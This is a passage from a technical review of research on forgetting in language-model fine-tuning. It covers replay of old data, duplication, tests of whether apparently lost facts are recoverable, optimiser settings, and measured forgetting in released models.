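where a larger a means faster forgetting. The table gives a for the 7-billion-weight model at three points in its pre-training. One test rewords a single sentence from the passage, and the other requires combining several.

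| Tokens of pre-training | Reworded test, identical passages | Reworded test, varied passages | Combination test, identical passages | Combination test, varied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that duplication speeds up forgetting. This holds for the first two rows, but in the last row the identical passages were forgotten no faster on one test and more slowly on the other. The last row is the most relevant to fine-tuning because it is closest to a finished model. The modest difference is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that an old fact's own wording hardly affected whether the model kept it.

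Verbatim repetition can also make a skill easier to lose in later training. For *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Ely Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One version trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another trained on the same problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass over 8,544 unrelated instructions, the first version fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the second stayed at 95%. The loss therefore came from repeating the solutions rather than the problems. It occurred when the later training continued with the same LoRA weights. Merging those weights into the model and training new ones prevented the loss at this stage, but not in a harsher test.

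Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeating a moderately sized subset of the data many times during pre-training does the most damage. They reproduced this peak in damage in a linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that it can arise from a trade-off between memorising the duplicates and learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

### Where replay itself does harm

All of these comparisons repeated text that the model was meant to learn, and none repeated pre-training text to protect older knowledge. Replaying a small set of old passages again and again can be the same mistake, however. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that when a model learned invented biographies alongside the same Wikipedia passages in every pass, it memorised the passages, and its perplexity on other Wikipedia text rose from 24.6 to 172. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the probability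 the model gave the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to about a seventh of what it had been. The researchers therefore used new passages in every pass. Bethune and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with their smallest pools of replay text.

Replaying old texts can still help when they make up only a small part of training. Sheikh replaced 6.25% of the later data with the solutions that the drilled model had already trained on eight times. In a gentle round of instruction training, the drilled model lost 1.1 points more than a model that had trained on each solution once. Without replay, it lost 13.1 points more. In a harsher round, it ended at 91.5% accuracy with replay and 59.3% without. Chen and colleagues also replayed exact copies of their facts.

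Another option is to store only the old questions and generate new answers to them. *Cortex* (2026) also describes teaching a model facts one after another. With this kind of replay, accuracy on the first 25 facts stayed at 96% to 98% after the model was taught 25 more. Replay improved retention with both methods the researchers used to write facts into the model.

One result is evidence against replaying general text. Chen and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3-8B kept facts from pre-training, using questions it could already answer before any fine-tuning. The table shows the share it still answered correctly after fine-tuning, with and without general text in the mixture.

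| Known facts | Fine-tuning data | Nothing added | Knowledge Pile | Scientific papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Other facts | 30.3% | 51.6% | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 25.9% | 54.6% | 63.0% | 55.6% |
| PopQA | Chat, maths or code | 24.4% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| TriviaQA | Chat, maths or code | 36.6% | 18.1% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Adding general text roughly doubled retention when the model was learning other facts but lowered it when the model was learning chat, maths or code. The form of the answers probably explains much of this difference. The test accepts only an exact match, and training on facts gives the model practice at short answers. Training on chat, maths or code gives it little such practice, and the added passages teach it to write long continuations. MMLU scores also suggest a problem with form. Guessing would give about 25%, but the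 model scored between 17.5% and 19.0% without REMIX and between 21.5% and 27.0% with it.

The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that general text erased any facts, but they do show that the benefit of replay can depend on the format of the replayed text. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code but still needs short factual answers from it would probably do better replaying some short questions and answers along with web pages than replaying web pages alone.

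## Tests of whether the knowledge is lost or only hard to reach

When a model no longer answers "Italy" to a question about Milan, the fact may be gone from its weights, or the weights may still hold it but fail to produce it. *Forgetting in Language Models* counts any change in a model's outputs on old data as forgetting, which covers both cases. However, a trainer can restore a lost fact only by repeating it, while a fact that the weights still hold may return after training on something else. Ghosal and colleagues' account, in which a fine-tuned model gives too little attention to names, describes one way to lose access to a stored fact.

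### How recovery tests work

The most convincing test is to retrain the fine-tuned model briefly on data that does not contain the facts it now gets wrong, then ask about those facts again. If the right answers return, the weights must still have held the facts. If the answers stay wrong, the facts may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

An easier test is to change the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues review earlier work in which abilities that seemed lost returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, or when researchers added part of the reasoning or even a meaningless suffix.

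Researchers can also examine a model's internal states with a linear probe, a common tool described in *LUMOS* (2026). The model processes each question twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by a wrong one, and the researchers record its internal state at the last token. They train a simple classifier on these states to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, then apply it to new questions. If it succeeds, the states still carry information about which answer is right, even if the model would answer incorrectly. But this tests recognition, which is easier than recall, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

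O'Neill and colleagues used a simpler internal check, the probability the model gives to the original statement of a fact. They trained the model on 20 invented facts, one after another, and found 54 cases over three runs in which it failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the original statement had kept 69% of the log-probability it gained when the model learned the fact. They call this evidence indirect because they did not show that the answers could be recovered. The later facts also used the same two formats, so training on them may have made any statement in those formats more likely.

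### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on questions about the same people until it answered nearly all of them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 more invented people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10%.

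The researchers saved copies of the model throughout this training and retrained each one for a single pass on half of the original questions. On the other half, copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Because the facts were invented, retraining on one half could hardly have taught the model the answers to the other, so it had kept almost all the facts it seemed to have forgotten.

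Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the fine-tuning on the original questions had, apparently undoing that fine-tuning, while later steps changed them in other directions. But the old and new questions had the same form, so the model can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions of that form.

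Freezing the lowest layers raised the final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44% without any old data. Replay worked better, giving 77% when the researchers kept a fifth of the original questions in the training data and 81% when they kept half. Retraining afterwards on half of the questions had given 96% on the rest, so even the models trained with replay probably retained more knowledge than their accuracy reflected.

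Unrelated data can sometimes restore an ability too. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 on eight tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded while it learned a later one.

### Restoring a model with web text

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), tried to restore fine-tuned models by training them on text like their pre-training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights for ten passes over the Alpaca instructions, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy for one pass on web text with about as many tokens as the Alpaca dataset. They chose passages that Llama already predicted well to avoid teaching the models anything new.

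Zhang and colleagues tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC. In the early copies, web text raised scores to the original level or above it. After about four passes over Alpaca for the smaller model and two for the larger one, web text raised scores only part of the way back to the original level. They call the first stage pseudo forgetting and the second actual forgetting.

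Every copy regained nearly all of its original ability to predict web text, including those whose test scores did not recover. A model can therefore have a low pre-training loss and still have lost knowledge, as happened in some of Thede and colleagues' replay experiments.

Part of the recovery in the early stage could be relearning, since Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether the web text contained answers to the test questions. However, about 40,000 passages would include only a little of what MMLU covers. In the later stage, longer or different retraining might have restored more.

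The models also memorised more of Alpaca's answers as training went on, and kept them after the restoration. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this memorisation causes the real loss. If so, the loss would come from repeating examples verbatim, but they did not compare ten passes over Alpaca with equally long training on fresh instructions.

### Why real loss comes later

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for the two stages. They pre-trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, but could still interpret those expansions in a text and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

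The explanation depends on Adam, the usual method for updating weights, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions, because random steps partly cancel. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

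Luo and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate slows the decay of internal representations more than it slows the change in outputs. At a tenth of the learning rate, a model would take ten times as many steps to stop producing the missing expansions, but a hundred times as many to lose its understanding of them. A low learning rate thus lengthens the period in which a recovery test would succeed. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented the decay of internal representations.

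They saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers put it back into the training before the deterioration, but relearned it much less readily if they did so afterwards. In both experiments, fine-tuning left something out rather than adding new facts, so the timing could differ when new facts compete with old ones.

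### What decides whether recall returns

The experiments above needed an intervention to restore the lost answers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes recall that returns while the model is still training on new facts, without any replay. The researchers tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 facts from CounterFact, a collection of simple statements on topics such as headquarters and citizenship. Before fine-tuning, the model got 87% of the facts right.

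The model was taught randomly assigned facts about 250 invented people in one run and the manufacturers of real products in another. No new answer began with the same token as any old answer.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% because every training document stated facts, which made the model more likely to give an answer instead of some other continuation. Recall then fell in both runs. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled at two points and the effect of removing one direction of change from the weights.

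| New facts | Training steps | Old facts | Old facts, direction removed | New facts | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Recall of the old facts partly recovered when they were about invented people but kept falling when they were about real products. According to the paper, training reverses the general push towards the new answers only when that push stops helping the model. The push keeps helping with real products because a car's name, for example, suggests a carmaker, whereas an invented person's name suggests no particular employer.

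Regaining recall does not mean that a model forgot less overall. At step 400, the model trained on products still recalled more old facts than the one trained on invented people. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and they tested only one pre-trained model.

The evidence that the old facts survived is stronger. For each weight matrix, the researchers calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted the part along the single direction that accounted for the most change. That part was typically only about 15% of the squared size of the change. With invented people, subtracting it raised recall of the old facts at step 80 from 28% to 77% without further training. Subtracting a change of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

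The edit also removed many of the new facts, but in the run with products it did more than return the model to an earlier point in its training. The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. At the point in training when the unedited model recalled 66% of the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones.

A small transformer trained on invented biographies was then trained on new data. At its worst point, it recalled only 12% of the old facts whose answers the new data did not use. For 86% of these facts, however, it still ranked the correct answer above every other old answer in that group. The model preferred the new answers, but it could usually still tell which old answer was correct.

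### Output weights for words that disappear

A model can also lose access to a fact by becoming unable to produce the word that expresses it. A language model's last layer has a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its weights and the model's internal state. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much forgetting to the output weights of tokens that are rare or absent in the new data.

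At each position in the training text, the gradient for the output weights of token t is

(p − 1) × h if t is the correct next token, and p × h if it is not,

where p is the probability the model gave to t. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. If a model trains only on Korean text, "Italy" is hardly ever the correct next token. Its score is pushed down at almost every position and hardly ever back up.

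Each push is tiny because p is tiny, but Adam enlarges it. Adam's step is approximately

η × average gradient / (typical size of the gradient + ε),

where ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. When the gradient always has the same sign, its average is about as large as its typical size, so the step is close to η however small the gradient is. For a typical size of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 83% of a full step. If ε is 10⁻⁴ instead, it moves by only 0.05%.

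Han and colleagues trained eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean, raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output weights only. In the seven models that trained stably at their best learning rate, this prevented 39% to 68% of the rise in loss on old text, and the models learned Korean about as well as they did without the change. In a separate test on five models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing the corresponding input weights prevented almost none of it.

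A trainer can roughly predict this problem by counting how many of the next tokens in old text are rare in the new data. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, 34% were rare in the maths data, 56% in the code and 63% in the Korean text. Loss rose in the same order, by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66. The change to ε prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting on English instructions, which use mostly familiar words, compared with 30% to 43% on Korean instructions.

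Combining the change to ε with replay prevented more forgetting than either did alone. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1% replay prevented 28% of the forgetting, the change to ε prevented 70%, and the two together prevented 80%. With OLMo 2 1B, the figures were 38%, 43% and 74%.

Han and colleagues also tried to remove the drift in the output weights after training, but this recovered less than 5% of the loss. They explain that other changes to the same weights had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone upset the balance. The edit to OLMo in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* worked much better, but it changed the layers below the output weights rather than the output weights themselves. The two papers also use different measures. Han and colleagues' main results measure the loss on old text, which doesn't show how many facts the models could no longer state.

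### Similar formats

If fine-tuning mainly disrupts access, data in a familiar format might disrupt it less. Wen and Zhang (2025) suggest in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that formats close to the pre-training data preserve knowledge better. They tested 50 facts they had changed in GPT-2 XL, such as the claim that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and 100 facts it had learned in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, short factual statements, film reviews to classify, or instructions, after removing text that shared key words with the tested facts.

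The format of the later data did affect the changed facts, but the effect depended on the editing method. Facts written with ROME, which alters one layer to store a short statement, survived best when the later data was also short statements. They survived less well when it was web text, even though that is closer to what GPT-2 XL read in pre-training. Facts written by ordinary fine-tuning or by the editing method MALMEN survived poorly when the later data was short statements. For ROME, then, matching the format of the edit probably mattered more than matching the pre-training data.

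The original facts showed no such pattern. The model retained about 80% of them whichever format it trained on, and retention had already fallen to that level after the editing. The test used only 100 facts, so it could have missed a difference of several points, but it does not support the idea that a familiar format protects what a model learned in pre-training.

When the model lost a changed fact, it rarely went back to the original one. For example, after two training passes over web text, its most likely answer for the developer of Windows Mobile was Intel, rather than Apple (the changed fact) or Microsoft (the original).

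### Whether general text can restore recall

If fine-tuning has only blocked access to a fact, general text could restore that access without stating the fact. A web page about Italian cooking doesn't contain Milan's location, but each time "Italy" is the correct next word, training raises that word's score again. Varied text also has many different continuations, which would counteract a general push towards the answers in the new data. This would help explain why general text preserved trivia facts in Chen and colleagues' experiments even though it almost never mentioned them.

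A very simple memory model in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests how far replaying some old facts protects the others. When 16 of the 128 old facts were replayed, recall of the rest was 50% at the worst point of training, compared with 17% without replay. By the end, it was 62% compared with 54%. Replay countered the push that affected all the facts but did little against the slow interference between individual facts. Facts that fade through this interference probably need to be replayed themselves.

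Han and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that replay works mainly by preserving vocabulary. If 1% replay mostly repaired the output weights of missing words, changing ε should have prevented a smaller share of the forgetting when replay was also used. In Qwen, the change prevented 72% of the forgetting that remained with replay and 70% of the forgetting without it.

Zhang and colleagues' restoration with web text is the closest anyone has come to a direct test. A stricter version would use text that researchers had checked for the tested facts, as Zheng and colleagues could do with invented people. It would also track each fact separately instead of averaging over multiple-choice questions.

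## Forgetting measured in released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the models themselves and could change one thing at a time. Released models have usually gone through several rounds of training after pre-training, together called post-training, with data and settings chosen to make a good product. Comparing a released model with the version it started from shows how much forgetting post-training causes in practice, but rarely shows why.

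### Answers lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with their starting versions on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 subjects. They counted lost and gained answers as described earlier, with the correction for guessing. They call a change low if it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate if it affects 10% to 20%, and high if it affects more than 20%.

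| Type of training | Examples | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate, more in maths models | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, most in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Large in maths and logic |
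| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low, except in maths |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Minimal to high | Low to moderate |

Instruction tuning and reasoning training caused the most forgetting in the subjects that depend most on recalling facts, while maths scores rose. Larger models generally forgot less.

The percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model could never answer. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model really lost about 10 answers, which is on the border between low and moderate forgetting. But it had known only 47 answers, so it lost about a fifth of what it knew.

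Among the chat models with a lot of reasoning data, the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix of subjects, lost a small to moderate number of answers. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrower set of coding problems, lost many. This difference might favour repetition, since a broad mix probably has more in common with pre-training data, but the code models also often failed to answer in the expected form. When the options were numbers, for example, they gave the number instead of the letter next to it. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to judge such answers, but still found no single factor that explained the results for this group.

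Two features of the test make it hard to tell how much knowledge was lost. First, base models received a few worked examples with each question, while instruction-tuned models received none and had to reason step by step, so the prompt changed along with the model. Second, the answers were sampled with some randomness. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its answer will change from right to wrong between two runs a quarter of the time, even with no training in between. The correction for guessing does not account for this, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise in the estimate but does not remove the effect.

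### The same prompt before and after

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared several models to choose one for a competition in which models had to recall facts, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died, without looking anything up. They asked the models for 100 areas and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models the same unfinished sentences to complete, and also asked the tuned versions the questions in a chat format.

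The last column of the table comes from a larger test of six kinds of fact. It shows how much the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when the researchers replaced the base model with the tuned one and changed nothing else in their procedure.

| Model | Areas, base | Areas, tuned, same prompt | Areas, tuned, chat | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% | 0.085 |
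| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.016 |

Instruction tuning therefore reduced factual recall considerably in two of the models and very little in the other two. Size does not explain the difference, since one of the two 27-billion-weight models lost much more than the other. The unfamiliar sentence format doesn't explain it either, because Gemma 3 did almost as badly when tested in a chat.

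Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts. In their tests, the base 27B model gave the right area at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of the questions, but the tuned one did so for only 69%. The right answers became much less likely, but the experiments on spurious forgetting showed that retraining can recover a fact even if it never appears in a dozen attempts. Khalil and Mourad did not try retraining. They also did not compare the data used to tune the four models, so their results don't show whether Gemma 3's tuning repeated less of its pre-training data than Gemma 2's did.

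### Changes in behaviour as well as knowledge

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven released chat models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. Because they did the fine-tuning themselves, they could use the same settings for every model. They then ran 28 benchmarks covering what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how reliably it follows instructions.

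The table shows the change in some of these scores, as a percentage of the original score, after instruction tuning on legal data.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3 | −11.3 | Little change |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Verbosity | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

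The fall in knowledge and skills came mainly from maths and coding tests, so it is weak evidence that the models lost facts. The largest changes were in behaviour. Some may be harmless, such as shorter answers, which many users would welcome. Others would be a nuisance, such as the 54.9% fall in how often Gemma attempted incomplete requests and the fall of up to 29.4% in Llama's accuracy in other languages. Qwen was the most stable family overall, but after legal training its 80-billion-weight model scored 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this drop, since the model scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test.

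The amount of forgetting depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, lowered the average score by less than 3%, while instruction tuning lowered it by 12.7%. Applying direct preference optimisation after instruction tuning also restored some of the lost abilities.

Thede and colleagues tested whether more general data would reduce forgetting. Half of the mixture they used for legal instruction tuning was general data. In one test they replaced the whole mixture with an equal amount of general instructions from Tulu 3, and in another they removed the general half. Neither change had a consistent effect. For example, Tulu 3 slightly increased forgetting in maths and reasoning but made the models more reliable when questions were reworded.

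This result limits what one can expect from adding general instructions, but it is not a test of replaying pre-training text or the model's own answers. Shi and colleagues found that general instructions protected chat models much better when the original model had written the answers. Tulu 3's answers are more like those from other writers.

Averaging the new weights with the original ones and using LoRA with fewer trainable weights both reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less about law. Harmon and colleagues found that mixing even a small share of the original weights into OpenThinker3 severely damaged the model, which then often repeated phrases without reaching an answer. Averaging slightly improved an older version, OpenThinker-7B. Harmon and colleagues suggest that averaging fails when the two sets of weights have moved too far apart.

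The two groups' results also differ on model size, since larger models were not consistently more stable in the CapTrack tests. One possible reason is that the CapTrack researchers used the same settings for every size, while the developers of the models Harmon and colleagues tested could adjust the settings for each one.

### Early evidence from BERT

Before chat models existed, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) studied whether a larger fine-tuning dataset protects facts in *BERTnesia*. They used BERT, a model with about 110 million weights that learned by filling in missing words in Wikipedia and a collection of books. They tested its knowledge with statements such as "The capital of Germany is [blank]". Because fine-tuning mostly changes the last layers, they trained a separate output layer to read answers from each of BERT's 12 layers.

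They continued the fill-in training on either about 500 Wikipedia articles from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, or 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a web search dataset. The larger dataset did not reduce forgetting. On T-REx, a large set of facts taken from Wikipedia, BERT's score fell from 34% to 23% with SQuAD and to 21% with MS MARCO.

An extended version, *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021), followed individual facts. It counted a fact as forgotten if some layer of the original BERT gave the right answer but no layer of the fine-tuned model did. Across four sets of facts, the model fine-tuned on SQuAD forgot an average of 24% of what the original BERT had answered correctly, and the one fine-tuned on MS MARCO forgot 42%.

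The researchers also estimated that MS MARCO contained 38% of the tested T-REx facts and SQuAD 11%. Yet the model trained on MS MARCO forgot 43% of the T-REx facts BERT had known, compared with 21% for the model trained on SQuAD. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that more factual overlap means better retention.

There are several reasons not to read it that way. The tested facts were much sparser in MS MARCO, at about 1.4 per thousand passages compared with 34 in SQuAD. Training on MS MARCO also took far longer, with three epochs over millions of passages, so the weights had more time to drift. SQuAD, the smaller dataset, restated fewer of the tested facts, but its text comes from Wikipedia, so it was much closer to BERT's pre-training data and may have been identical to some of it. The estimate also counted a fact as present whenever one passage contained both its subject and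 its answer, so a football report that mentioned Milan and Italy would have counted as stating where Milan is.

The training task affected how much a model forgot, even when the text was the same. A model trained to find answers to questions in the SQuAD articles forgot 55% of BERT's facts, more than twice as many as one trained to fill in missing words in the same articles. Wallat and colleagues had retrained the output layers, so the model had not simply lost its old way of giving answers.

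### Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where more exposure to pre-training data did not help a model retain it better. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pre-training, using the same conversations for every copy and choosing the best learning rate for each.

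Before fine-tuning, the copies that had been pre-trained for longer always did better. After fine-tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several general tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and 3% worse on a test of following instructions. Its scores on the general tests matched those of a copy pre-trained on half as many tokens. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model did not show this effect when pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

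Springer and colleagues studied the cause by pre-training small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and adding random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise raised the prediction error more in models pre-trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Extra pre-training therefore improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights, and beyond some point the harm from this sensitivity outweighs the improvement.

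The OLMo-1B comparison has a complication, which the researchers point out. The learning rate falls during pre-training, so the later copy had also trained at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this fall causes the fragility. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. If the sharpness is λ, moving the weights a distance d from the lowest point in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about

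½ × λ × d².

The same change to the weights raises the loss twice as much when the sharpness, λ, is twice as high. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηλ, so training is stable only if λ is below 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp regions. If the rate falls to a tenth, the model can settle where the loss is up to ten times as sharp. Language models use more complicated training methods, and Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that they follow this rule.

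Differences in the final learning rate cannot explain the results for the small models, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Both are consistent with the finding in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a high learning rate in pre-training reduced later forgetting.

These experiments don't show that repeating old data is harmful. They varied the length of pre-training, not how many times the model processed the same documents, and fine-tuning included none of the old text.

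### A large model trained with replay

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* reports results for replay in a model meant for practical use. Its developer, Locai Labs, wanted to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of the command line to Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights. Of the roughly 116,000 training examples, about 15,000 were replayed post-training data and about 10,000 were text generated by Nemotron itself. Together these made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line examples were very long.

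Jupiter-N improved at its new tasks and did not get worse at the old ones that Locai Labs tested. It scored 94.0% on school maths problems, compared with 93.6% for Nemotron, and followed instructions at least as well as Nemotron did. Locai Labs credits replay for this.

The results don't isolate the effect of replay, however, because there was no 120-billion-weight run without it. Training also used LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass over the data, each of which could have limited forgetting by itself. The tests included no factual questions in English. Jupiter-N did better on exam questions in Welsh, but this could be because its Welsh improved rather than because it retained more facts.

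Locai Labs did compare versions with and without self-generated replay in a 4-billion-weight Nemotron model:

| Model | Instruction following | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned without replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned with replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

Replay seems to have restored most of the lost instruction-following ability but none of the lost maths ability. This comparison is uncertain because the developer also changed the learning rate and other settings between runs, and the report warns against treating the runs as a controlled experiment.

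### What changes between two released models

Most pre-training corpora are secret, so researchers can rarely measure how much a model's pre-training and fine-tuning data overlap, and without that measurement they can't attribute its forgetting to the overlap. Even for OLMo-2-7B, whose corpus is public, Feng and colleagues used the model's loss as a stand-in for how familiar each example was.

Models also differ in ways other than overlap. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 had different pre-training, so their tuning data may have little to do with the gap in factual recall. A developer who switches to a new dataset will often change the learning rate too, and this alone can change how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on the same conversations at a range of learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher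 learning rates had lost more of their general abilities.

Their explanation is that doubling the step size roughly doubles the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. For example, if a step of size s lowers the loss by s − s²/2, a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. For the same total improvement, the larger steps change the representations 1.8 times as much. If one released model forgets more than another, the cause could therefore be its learning rate rather than its data.

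Released models are also a selected group. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in them than earlier research on continual learning had suggested. Developers have probably learned to choose training methods that cause less forgetting, but they also test their models before release and are unlikely to publish one that has forgotten a lot. If a lack of replay caused severe forgetting, many of the affected models may never have been released.

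Nemotron's published data would allow a much better test. A developer could fine-tune two copies of the model on the same new examples, with the same learning rate and number of steps, add replay to only one, and test both on facts that aren't in the replayed text.
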